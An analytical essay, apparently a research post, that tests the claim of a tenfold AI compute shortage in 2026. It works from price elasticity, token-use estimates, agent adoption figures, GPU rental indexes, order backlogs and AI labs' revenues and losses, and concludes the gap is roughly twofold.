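Efficiency gains reduce the demand for compute if the elasticity is below 1 and raise it if the elasticity is above 1, though not always by much. In a market that starts in balance, a tenfold efficiency gain creates a tenfold shortfall at the old price of compute only if the elasticity is 2 and supply stays fixed. That shortfall would end if the price of compute rose to 3.2 times its old level, and each task would still cost about a third of what it did before.

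The formula also assumes that compute is the whole cost of a task and that the seller passes on all of the saving. If compute makes up half the price and the rest covers staff, sales and profit, a tenfold efficiency gain cuts a $1.00 price only to $0.55. At an elasticity of 1.2, use then roughly doubles and total compute falls by about 80%. Total compute would rise only if the elasticity were above about 3.9. The rebound is therefore likely to be strongest where compute is most of the cost, as it may be for a coding agent that runs for hours.

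A developer whose training methods become ten times as efficient can train the same model for a tenth of the cost or spend the same amount on a better one. If every developer keeps its budget unchanged, demand for training compute stays the same, which is equivalent to an elasticity of 1. Demand grows only if the better results persuade developers to spend more.

Reliable measurements of the price elasticity of demand for AI services are scarce, because prices usually fall while models improve. Suppose the price of a task falls tenfold and use grows a hundredfold, but better models alone would have increased use tenfold. The price cut then accounts for only the other factor of ten, so the elasticity is 1. Attributing all the growth to the price cut would give an elasticity of 2.

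Anthropic's recent history is ambiguous in the same way. Its training methods are efficient enough to keep most of its 2026 models below 10²⁶ operations, yet it spent more on compute in three months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Efficiency has not stopped the company's demand for compute from growing. But Claude also became far more capable during that time, and customers may have wanted much more of it even if the price had not fallen.

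## Estimating demand from use of the models

OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and a scaling law for training can't predict how much they will want. An analyst can estimate it from the way people use the models:

chips needed = users × tokens per second per user × operations per token ÷ operations per second that one chip sustains

The first three factors give the number of operations that all the users need each second. Dividing that number by the speed of a chip gives the number of chips needed.

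### Where to find the four numbers

Companies announce how many users they have, but they count them over different periods. OpenAI's ChatGPT has roughly a billion weekly users, while Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Many people use both, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

Tokens per user are harder to find. The usual method is to divide a company's total tokens by its number of users. The total should include the text a model reads, its hidden reasoning and its answers. An agent reads much more than it writes because it rereads its instructions, files and earlier steps each time it acts. Developers store the results of processing this text, so rereading it takes much less computation than reading it the first time. Counting reread tokens as new therefore overstates the number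 of chips needed.

Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for that token, which in many recent models are only some of the total. Makers of freely downloadable models usually publish the number of active parameters, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't.

The speed a chip can sustain depends on how many requests it can process at once. To generate a token, the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. Batching requests saves time because each read serves every user in the batch. Longer requests take up more memory, so fewer fit in a batch.

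St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Microsoft in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*. GPUs that served only short requests ran batches 14 times as large as those on GPUs that served only long ones. Sorting requests by length roughly halved the number of GPUs needed for the same traffic. The data cover one peak hour in one region, but they suggest that a company could meet much more demand with the GPUs it already has.

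### A worked estimate for a billion users

This estimate assumes a billion users and a model with 100 billion active parameters, which takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. It also assumes that each H100-equivalent sustains 10% of its rated 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates 400,000 tokens a second for a rack of 72 GB200s running Kimi K2.5. That model has 32 billion active parameters, so the rack would sustain about 7% of its rated operations a second.

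On these assumptions, one H100-equivalent processes 990 tokens a second, or about 86 million a day. The number of chips needed then depends on how many tokens each person uses.

| Tokens per person per day | H100-equivalents needed | Compared with the 16 million running at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.6 million | 0.04× |
| 1.4 million | 16 million | 1× |
| 5 million | 58 million | 3.7× |
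| 14 million | 160 million | 10× |

A typical chatbot response takes 10¹⁴ operations, which is about 500 tokens for this model, so 50,000 tokens a day is a hundred responses. Five million tokens a day is 58 a second, roughly the output of one agent running continuously. A tenfold shortfall would require nearly three such agents for each of the billion users. For demand to be ten times what the 39 million H100-equivalents likely to be running at the end of 2026 could supply, each user would need about 33 million tokens a day.

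The calculation spreads use evenly over 24 hours. If people use the models twice as much in the busiest hour as in an average hour and won't wait, the company needs twice as many chips as calculated.

Changing one factor at a time in the estimate of 0.6 million shows which assumption matters most. The ranges below are judgements about what is plausible.

| Assumption | Range | H100-equivalents needed | Highest ÷ lowest |
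|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 0.5 to 5 billion | 0.3 to 2.9 million | 10 |
| Tokens per person per day | 5,000 to 5 million | 0.06 to 58 million | 1,000 |
| Active parameters | 30 to 400 billion | 0.2 to 2.3 million | 13 |
| Share of rated speed sustained | 30% to 5% | 0.2 to 1.2 million | 6 |

Estimated demand depends far more on tokens per person than on any other factor. With the other factors held fixed, the world would have plenty of chips if people kept chatting with AI, but a severe shortage if everyone ran agents all day.

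OpenAI's spending offers a check on the low end. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* puts OpenAI's spending on inference compute at $4 billion for August to December 2025. At $1.95 an hour, that would rent about 560,000 H100-equivalents for the five months. ChatGPT had nearly 800 million weekly users in August, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. If each used 50,000 tokens a day, the formula gives 470,000 H100-equivalents. The two figures are probably close partly by luck, because few people ask ChatGPT the hundred questions a day that 50,000 tokens implies, and the $4 billion also paid for software companies' use of the models and for chips that stood idle at night.

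By the same figures, closing a tenfold shortfall would cost far more than people paid in 2025. Renting 160 million H100-equivalents would cost about $7.50 a day for each of the billion users. OpenAI's revenue for those five months was $6 billion, or about $7.50 per user for the whole period. Spending per person would have to rise about 150-fold to cover the chips alone, unless compute became much cheaper.

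### How many tokens companies process

Google publishes the most useful totals. In May 2026 it was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion (3.2 × 10¹⁵) tokens a month across its products, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Under the assumptions above, processing that many tokens would take about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Google probably had about 3.4 million running at the end of 2025, so this estimate is at least possible. The estimate may be too high, because Google adds AI answers to ordinary web searches and has good reason to use a small model for them.

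For the world to need 160 million H100-equivalents, people would have to use about 130 times as many tokens as Google processed that month.

The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, written about an earlier total, objects that such numbers mostly reflect computing effort rather than real usage. A model that reasons for longer uses more tokens to answer the same question. Those hidden tokens need chips too, so the objection matters for estimating demand but not for counting chips. Many of the tokens come from features that Google chose to add to free products, so their number is weak evidence of what anyone would pay for.

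The number of tokens that outside companies buy through Google's programming interface (API) is better evidence. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) reported 7 billion a minute. Rijo reports nearly 32 billion a minute a year later, about 4.6 times as many. Serving 32 billion tokens a minute would take roughly 540,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the growth may have come from customers who switched from other developers, which would not add to world demand.

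Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for OpenAI, studied the company's coding agent Codex in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. They report that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the median employee in a legal role, the increase was 13-fold.

### How many people use agents

Greg Brockman bases his case for a shortage on how few people use agents so far. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, he puts the number in 2026 at 10 million or perhaps 20 million, compared with a billion for ChatGPT. He adds that "the depth of usage is also tiny compared to where we’re going".

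By the formula, if 15 million people each ran an agent that wrote 5 million tokens a day, they would need about 0.9 million H100-equivalents. If all of ChatGPT's users did the same, they would need 58 million. Both the number of users and the use per person could therefore grow a great deal, but the calculation doesn't show that they will, or at what price.

Agents have reached only a small part of the market by other measures too. Wharton's *From Asking to Doing*, a summary of the Codex study, reports that fewer than 1% of consumers use agentic tools like Codex, compared with 17% of people inside companies and nearly everyone at OpenAI. If everyone in those companies used agents, the number of users there would rise about sixfold. Among consumers it could rise more than a hundredfold, but consumers are the least likely to pay for an agent that works all day.

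Adoption is fast. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *The next era of knowledge work* reports more than 5 million active users a week. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the number of individual users who aren't software developers had grown 137-fold since August 2025. Such multiples are easiest to reach from a very small base, though, and OpenAI notes that not all of these people use Codex the way an engineer does.

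Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had delegated at least one task to it that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated the times, and the sample included only people who had let OpenAI train on their requests. Someone who has delegated one long task also may not use Codex daily, so an analyst can't calculate average tokens per person from this percentage.

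### Jensen Huang's hundredfold increase

At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2025, Jensen Huang said that agents and reasoning had made the need for computation easily a hundred times greater than people had expected a year earlier. He got that figure by multiplying two factors of ten. He reasoned that a model that works through a problem step by step writes about ten times as many tokens, and that it has to write them ten times as fast or the user will lose patience.

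The first factor of ten is reasonable, since ten times as many tokens take about ten times as many operations. The second is doubtful, because generating tokens faster does not add operations. A chip that finishes a request in a tenth of the time can start the next one sooner.

Faster answers are more expensive to provide, because a chip that has to answer quickly can serve fewer users at once. According to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence*, the company offers its GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for twice the price. If the price reflects the cost, and the same relationship holds at higher speeds, a tenfold increase in speed makes each token about six times as expensive. Huang's hundredfold increase would then be closer to sixtyfold for someone waiting at a screen and closer to tenfold for an agent that works overnight.

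Huang also compared the new need with an old forecast, not with the supply of chips. Even if he was right, chips would be a hundred times short only if supply had stayed at the level people once thought sufficient. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it grows a hundredfold in just under four years.

So far, overall use has grown much less than a hundredfold. The Decoder's figures imply that Google processed fewer than 490 trillion tokens in May 2025, so its volume grew at least 6.5-fold in the year to May 2026. That growth came after Google had introduced reasoning models. Huang's hundredfold figure better describes the increase in one person's use when they switch from asking a chatbot questions to running agents. Use by OpenAI's researchers rose halfway to that figure in seven months.

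### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI's researchers are probably the heaviest users of AI for whom good figures exist. In mid-August 2026 the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), citing a later OpenAI study, reports that the median was $2,400 by October. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports up to $23,000 a day for the top researchers.

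Converting $2,400 a day into chips gives a wide range:

- OpenAI charges $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million written for GPT-5.6 Terra, one of its cheaper models. At those prices, $2,400 buys 1.2 billion tokens read or 200 million written. With the assumptions of the worked estimate, this takes between 2 and 14 H100-equivalents.
- In late 2025, inference compute cost OpenAI about two-thirds of its revenue. Two-thirds of $2,400 is $1,600, enough to rent 34 H100-equivalents for a day. This is probably too high, because the company's inference costs also covered hundreds of millions of people who paid nothing.

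Even the low end is far above the worked estimate for an agent running continuously. The average researcher's agents ran for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, equivalent to about two agents running around the clock. In the worked estimate, two such agents need about 0.12 of a chip. At 58 tokens a second, the researcher's agents would write fewer than 10 million tokens a day, costing about $115 on Terra. Most of the $2,400 must therefore pay for what the agents read, for more expensive models or for faster output.

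This strengthens the case for a shortage if other people come to use agents in the same way. At 34 H100-equivalents each, 1.1 million people would use all the chips likely to be running at the end of 2026. If a billion office workers each used agents 1% as much as the median OpenAI researcher does, or $24 worth a day, they would need about 340 million H100-equivalents, nearly nine times the number likely to be running.

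But those office workers or their employers would have to pay about $6,000 each for 250 working days, or $6 trillion a year. That is around 5% of the world's economic output. There is a tenfold shortage only if customers would pay something like this at today's prices. Falling prices would make the bill smaller and attract more use, but then the claim would be about demand at a future price.

### How far other workers resemble AI researchers

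OpenAI's researchers don't pay for the compute they use, whereas a law firm that had to rent the same chips would ask whether each use was worth the money. *Research acceleration* reports that in August, when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in one week, but researchers offset about 85% of that drop by using more GPUs for other models.

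Research also suits agents unusually well because much of it is writing code and running experiments, where a computer can often check whether something works. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* summarises a test of whether AI could do Epoch's own work. The best models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts. An agent can spend all night making a program faster, but it is less clear what overnight work it could do for a nurse or a sales manager.

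Even at OpenAI, use by researchers has grown faster than use by other teams. From November 2025 to June, the median researcher's token use grew 50-fold and the median lawyer's grew 13-fold, so the ratio between them increased by a factor of nearly four. For illustration, if the lawyer used half as many tokens as the researcher in November, the lawyer would use about an eighth as many by June. Lawyers' use is still growing very quickly, so agents are also useful to people other than programmers.

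The researchers' use of agents can't keep doubling every month for long. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson valued that use at API prices. If the median continued to double from $2,400 a day per researcher, it would reach nearly $10 million a day within a year. Part of the growth may come from a switch to more expensive models. Between August and October, the median researcher's dollar figure quadrupled, while the average running time of agents less than doubled, from 3.1 to 5.7 workdays.

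A long running time also doesn't mean that an agent achieves much. In OpenAI's data for the six months before September, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Researchers also complained to the company about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. People have to check what agents produce, and someone with ten agents may already have more output than they have time to check. Better models would ease this limit and make people willing to run agents for longer.

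### The pace of organisational change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a broader reason to expect slower growth. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. However good the model is, a hospital that wants agents to handle its records has to decide who is responsible for mistakes, give the agents access to old computer systems and retrain its staff. In the formula, both the number of users and the tokens per user would rise slowly, even if agents could already do the work.

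The Codex figures fit this argument. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff used the product, compared with 17% of people at other companies that had access to it. According to Wharton's summary, adoption depends less on the technology than on how well an organisation supports it. OpenAI's staff also have colleagues who built the product, no bill to pay and an employer that wants them to use it, so their higher use isn't surprising.

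Brockman sees the same difference as a sign of what is coming. He told Tae Kim about a member of OpenAI's communications team who uses Codex to organise press events, email the guests and ask about their dietary requirements. It took "a little bit of effort" to show her how to set it up, and then she was "flying". Other companies could catch up within a year or two if that is all it takes, but organising a press event is a small task in which mistakes do little harm, and most companies have no OpenAI engineer to help.

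Spending per agent may also stay below what researchers use. At the event where Brockman spoke, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, predicted that companies would keep the most powerful models for managing and reviewing work and use cheaper ones for most of the rest. This would reduce operations per token, even as the number of tokens grew. Levie still thought that demand for AI was growing faster than efficiency.

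There could be a shortage even if adoption is slow. A few million software developers using agents as heavily as OpenAI's researchers could use all the world's AI chips before most offices changed how they work. Their employers would need to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a year on agents for each developer. For a developer who earns $200,000, that makes sense only if the agents do the work of several more people.

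## Checking the gap against prices, rationing and orders

Scaling laws and counts of agents can be used to estimate how much compute people could use, but not how much they would pay for. The chip market gives some evidence of that. If customers wanted ten times the available compute at current prices, rents and waiting times would be very different from those in a market with a slight shortage.

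### What a tenfold shortage would look like

At a constant elasticity, the quantity demanded is proportional to price^(−elasticity). If rents are free to balance the market, the size of their rise therefore shows how much customers would want today at the old rent:

demand at the old price ÷ supply = (new price ÷ old price)^elasticity

A reasonable estimate of the rent on large contracts in 2025 is $1.95 an hour per H100-equivalent. If demand at that price had since grown to ten times supply, the rent would now be about $6.20 at an elasticity of 2 and $19.50 at an elasticity of 1. A Blackwell chip, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents, would rent for $15 to $49 an hour.

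If sellers held rents down instead, customers would have to wait. If buyers ordered ten times as many chips as manufacturers could deliver in a year, and nobody cancelled, the unfilled orders at the end of that year would equal nine years of production. Even if production then grew 2.5-fold, clearing them would take more than three and a half years. Sellers would also have no reason to offer discounts, because they could rent any returned chip to another customer at the same rate.

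### What rents imply

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, that rise implies customers would have wanted 1.3 times the supply at the old price. If it is 2, they would have wanted 1.7 times. For demand to be ten times supply, the elasticity would have to be about 8.8, which isn't plausible for the world as a whole because a 10% price rise would then cut use by more than half.

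Chip rents rose again in the autumn. Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, publishes an index of rental deals. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports its figures for the H100. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, reports those for the B200, a Blackwell chip, and also gives a rival index from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Chip and index | Period in 2026 | Rent per hour | Rise | Ratio at elasticity 1 | Ratio at elasticity 2 | Elasticity needed for a ratio of 10 |
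|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Ornn | early August to 7 September | $2.69 to $3.28 | 22% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 11.6 |
| B200, SemiAnalysis | early September to early December | $5.52 to $6.62 | 20% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 12.7 |
| B200, Ornn | early September to early December | $6.38 to $8.92 | 40% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 6.9 |

The two indexes for the B200 disagree by about a third on its current rent, and S&P's index puts it at $8.24. Most of the data come from neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out AI chips, and each index covers a different part of a fragmented market. Advertised rates can also differ from the prices customers pay. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour on one index of neocloud deals, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Comparing an old deal with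 a new advertisement could therefore show a 29% rise even if the market hadn't changed.

These changes each cover only a few months, so it also helps to compare late 2026 with the 2025 figure of $1.95. That comparison requires an estimate of the elasticity. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that customers' paid use of tokens rose 79% from October to November while the average price per token fell 39%, which gives a crude elasticity estimate of about 1.2.

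An elasticity of 1.2 is more defensible than 8.8, but one month of data is weak evidence for it. If use would have grown by 20% even at unchanged prices, the elasticity was only 0.8. The average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, which need less compute per token, so demand for chips may have grown much less than 79%.

| Rent in late 2026 | Per H100-equivalent | Ratio at elasticity 1 | At 1.2 | At 2 |
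|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, deals in mid-October, $2.74 | $2.74 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| B200, Ornn, early December, $8.92 | $3.57 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| SpaceX's Blackwells, large customers, $10–12 | $4.00–4.80 | 2.1–2.5 | 2.4–2.9 | 4.2–6.1 |
| SpaceX's Blackwells, small clusters before a price cut, $15.50 | $6.20 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 10 |

The last row reaches ten, but it uses the highest elasticity and the asking price of one seller, SpaceX, which cut that price in November. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, which summarises a SemiAnalysis report, gives the new rate for small clusters as $10 to $12, about what Anthropic and Google pay for large ones. The table probably also overstates the increase, because it compares short-term rents with a rate for long contracts, which is normally lower.

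The most reasonable reading of these rents is that the gap is about twofold. At an elasticity of 1.2, a tenfold gap would have pushed the rent for a Blackwell chip to about $33 an hour, nearly four times what Ornn reports.

The gap looks larger when measured from the cost of providing compute. At $38 billion per gigawatt and 480,000 GB200s per gigawatt, each chip costs about $79,000, including its share of the building. Spread over four years of continuous use, that is $2.26 an hour. If electricity, staff and interest brought the total to $4, a rent of $8.92 would be 2.2 times the cost. At a price equal to cost, customers would then want 2.6 times the supply if the elasticity is 1.2, and 5 times if it is 2. Ornn calculates that a B200 can earn back its purchase price in about nine months at current rents. This is a sign of real scarcity, because competition would normally stretch the payback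 period to years.

### Long contracts, subscriptions and usage limits

People who believe the gap is much larger reply that prices in this market don't move freely. Cloud companies sell most of their capacity on multi-year contracts, chatbot users pay a fixed monthly fee, and developers cap heavy users' usage rather than charge them more. Each of these can leave demand unmet without any price going up.

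Long contracts exaggerate scarcity in the short-term rents that the indexes record, even though they hide it from the customers who have them. Suppose the world has 10 million chips, and customers hold 9 million of them on contract at the old price. Customers without contracts would want 3 million at that price, so total demand is 12 million, or 1.2 times supply. If nobody sublets, the customers without contracts have to compete for the last million. At an elasticity of 1, their rent triples, and anyone who put that rent into the formula would conclude that demand was three times supply.

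Subscription limits are a better argument for a shortage, but they show unmet demand only at a price of zero. A customer who pays $20 a month and reaches a usage limit wants more compute than the developer will provide at no extra charge. Many of these customers could buy more tokens at the developer's usual price per token. If they don't, the extra use is worth less to them than that price.

Unmet demand from developers' customers can also raise chip rents. If Anthropic turns away a customer who would pay more than the rent of the chip needed to serve them, it can profit by renting another chip. When Anthropic and its competitors all do this, rents rise. This can take a long time, because a developer needs thousands of connected chips in one place and suitable clusters may already be rented. Over a year or more, though, a large queue of paying customers should raise rents.

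The rationing is well documented. In February 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was out of GPUs. A few weeks later, millions of people used ChatGPT's new image generator to turn photographs into drawings in the style of Studio Ghibli. *We Do Not Have Enough Compute* (Weinbach, 2025) describes how Altman publicly asked for GPUs in blocks of 100,000. OpenAI, Google and xAI had to move chips to their most popular products, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would delay its later products.

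Weinbach's numbers can be used to estimate how much compute the surge required. Roughly, 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips could handle 250,000 to 500,000 text requests at once. ChatGPT was at one point getting 5 million users an hour. If each kept the system busy for three minutes, OpenAI would have 250,000 requests running at any moment and need 50,000 to 100,000 Hoppers to handle them. It had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024. The surge was therefore a serious problem for OpenAI, but about a quarter more compute would probably have solved it.

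Rationing in 2025 is also weak evidence about late 2026. In March 2026, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) predicted in *Hello, Claude?* that inference prices would rise and that companies would have to decide which teams could use the best models. Token prices fell instead. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to cheaper freely downloadable models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

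A company that could serve only a tenth of the customers willing to pay its current price would gain nothing from a price war, because each cut would reduce its revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been able to afford their price cuts because their models became more efficient, and they may have wanted to win customers for the long term. Both explanations require that the companies had spare capacity or expected to have it soon.

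Chip rents and token prices moved in opposite directions for much of the year. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that the rent of a B200 rose 48% from late August to the end of November, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. This may be because developers' demand for chips for research has raised rents more than demand from their customers has.

### Backlogs, waiting times and vacancies

Cloud companies have said for nearly two years that capacity limits their sales. Tunguz quotes Safra Catz, then chief executive of Oracle, telling investors in March 2025 that the company was "still waving off customers or scheduling them out into the future". Satya Nadella warned in October 2025 that Microsoft might have chips in storage because it had no finished buildings to put them in. In February 2026 Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company, said capacity was the question that kept its leaders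 up at night.

These executives know their order books, and companies rarely admit to turning customers away. But none of the statements gives a ratio of demand to capacity, and a cloud company would have to turn customers away even if demand were only 5% above its capacity.

Published figures for orders are very large. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, count $1.3 trillion of data centre leases signed between January and mid-October 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic alone has about $800 billion of contracts for Google's TPUs and for GPUs.

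A backlog is a total for several years, so it has to be divided by the length of the contracts before it is compared with a year's supply. Skipping that step can easily produce a false factor of ten. Anthropic was spending almost $10 billion a quarter on compute in the summer of 2026, or about $40 billion a year, so its contracts amount to 20 years of spending at that rate. If the contracts run for ten years, however, they come to $80 billion a year, which is twice that rate.

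Waiting times are more useful because we can convert them into a ratio of orders to deliveries. If a customer who orders today waits a year, the unfilled orders ahead equal about a year of production. If those orders built up over one year, customers ordered about twice as much that year as manufacturers delivered.

Martin reports such waits. One reseller of Nvidia systems told companies that delivery could take eight to 12 months. Another got quotes of 12 to 16 weeks from Dell and MSI, while Supermicro, which had built up stock in advance, could ship some models in about two weeks. By the same reasoning, a wait of 12 to 16 weeks implies a ratio between 1.2 and 1.3, and some of that time is ordinary assembly. These ratios could be too low, because buyers who expect a long wait may not order at all. But the error would have to be very large for the true ratio to be ten, which is equivalent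 to nine years of unfilled orders.

*AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (Cawley, 2026) reports that data centre vacancies are still shrinking worldwide and that AI companies occupy new space as soon as builders finish it. This is good evidence that builders haven't yet overbuilt. It doesn't measure unmet demand, because a full building looks the same whether one more company wanted to move in or ten. Tenants can also rent space long before they have chips to put there.

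### Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's deal with SpaceX for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 costs up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025.

If the whole sum paid for the 280,000 H100-equivalents in Colossus 1, each would cost about $6.10 an hour, three times the 2025 rate. The true figure is lower because the price includes part of Colossus 2. Still, Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic paid a large premium. Few companies would agree to such a price unless they had customers waiting. Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than tripled in the previous quarter, and it needed chips that were already running.

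*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had trouble combining Colossus 1 with its other data centres because of delays in connecting them and mismatched chips. Anthropic was therefore paying a very high price for compute while SpaceX had a large data centre that it couldn't use well for its own models.

In July, Anthropic was reportedly discussing another data center lease, worth $10 billion, with Meta (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal*, 2026). Meta has its own frontier lab, so the talks suggest it valued some of its capacity at less than Anthropic would pay.

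By November, Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, which are older chips with the same calculating speed as the H100 and more memory. Their combined computing power is equal to about 18% of Colossus 1's. Anthropic may have newer chips arriving that do the same work more cheaply. But if it were ten times short of computing power, it would have kept the old chips as well.

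### Orders that overstate demand

Forss (2026) argues in *The AI infrastructure paradox* that announced demand is a poor guide to lasting investment. One reason is that buyers who expect a shortage have an incentive to order too much.

Suppose customers need 120 chips and manufacturers can deliver 100, so the true ratio of demand to supply is 1.2. Each customer places the same order with two suppliers, planning to cancel the slower one. The suppliers' order books now total 240 chips, and the ratio appears to be 2.4. If customers also double their orders because they expect to receive only half of what they order, the total reaches 480 and the ratio appears to be 4.8, even though the orders are reported accurately and customers still need only 120 chips.

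The same thing can happen with electricity. A developer that wants to build one 1-gigawatt data centre might ask five utilities for a connection and build wherever it gets one first. A forecaster who adds up the requests would then count 5 gigawatts of demand instead of 1.

The share of today's demand that is duplicated is unknown. A true ratio of demand to supply of 1.2 would appear as ten only if customers ordered, on average, more than eight times what they needed. That is unlikely for chips, since suppliers know their largest customers well and can ask for deposits. It is more plausible for grid connections, because a request may cost a developer little compared with the data centre.

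Suppliers can also create orders by lending customers the money or promising to cover their losses. Сизов reports that Nvidia has committed up to $118 billion to support data centre customers. It has also pledged to buy up to $32 billion of computing power from certain neoclouds if they can't earn enough from other customers. Together these equal more than a third of the $411 billion in revenue that analysts expect for Nvidia's current fiscal year, though the commitments may run for longer than a year. Martin adds that Nvidia uses its financial strength to turn demand from AI labs into sales.

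The $118 billion is close to the shortfall of roughly $100 billion that Nvidia expects next year. If all the supported purchases fell in that year, and none would have happened without Nvidia's help, the shortfall would nearly disappear. That is an extreme assumption, because many of the customers could probably have borrowed elsewhere at a higher interest rate, and their own customers pay to rent the chips for real work.

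The arrangement is risky mainly because of its timing. Nvidia's promises cost it almost nothing as long as a B200 can earn back its price in nine months. But if rents fell sharply, several neoclouds could ask for the money at the same time, just as new orders were falling. Supplier financing therefore makes demand look steadier than it is.

### What the labs earn and lose

AI companies' revenue is harder to inflate than their orders. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as demand grew for its newer models and its products for companies, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal show an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The loss in the second quarter was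 $10.1 billion.

The adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). OpenAI's full operating costs were therefore about $23.5 billion, and its customers covered 43% of them.

Sceptics conclude that much of the demand for AI exists only because investors cover more than half the cost. OpenAI would have needed to charge about 2.35 times as much to cover all its costs at the same level of use. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.2, customers would have used only 36% as much at those prices, so on this view OpenAI's sales overstate demand at full cost by a factor of almost three.

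That factor is an upper limit, because much of OpenAI's spending goes to research on future models. In late 2025 OpenAI spent about two-thirds of its revenue on inference compute, so it wasn't selling its services below the cost of the chips that ran them.

Anthropic's accounts show the same distinction more clearly. Downing reports that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, less than a third of which went to serving customers. The growth rates Dina gives imply revenue of about $16 billion in those six months, so Anthropic spent at most about 18 cents on compute to serve customers for each dollar they paid. However, its revenue includes sales through cloud partners, whose computing costs may appear elsewhere in the accounts. In the third quarter, its operating loss was only $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion.

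Anthropic's customers thus easily pay for the compute that serves them, and OpenAI's probably do too. Most of Anthropic's demand for chips comes from research, which depends on what the company and its investors expect to earn later. If those expectations fell, that research demand could disappear even if no customer left.

Revenue growth is the best evidence against the claim that demand is artificial. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI reports that it was approaching $45 billion by May. Supplier loans can't explain this increase, because it came from customers paying to use the models. Anthropic's chip supply can't have grown as fast. Its spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, so it must have been very short of compute for a few months.

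Anthropic's revenue growth puts a rough upper limit on its shortage of compute in January. In the third quarter, its revenue came to $68 billion a year, 7.5 times the rate at the start of January. If all of this demand had already existed in January, Anthropic would have needed 7.5 times the compute it had for customers. If that compute was a third of its total and its researchers had all they wanted, the whole company would have needed about 3.2 times the compute it had. This calculation treats revenue as a measure of compute, which understates the growth in use wherever prices fell. But assuming that every later customer was already waiting in January overstates the shortage by far more.

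Growth has slowed since then. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. In the November data from EconoTimes, spending on AI models grew 8% in a month, down from 40% in October, even though use was still rising fast. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the companies using AI the most are slowing their spending the fastest, because a fairly cheap model can now do much of their work.

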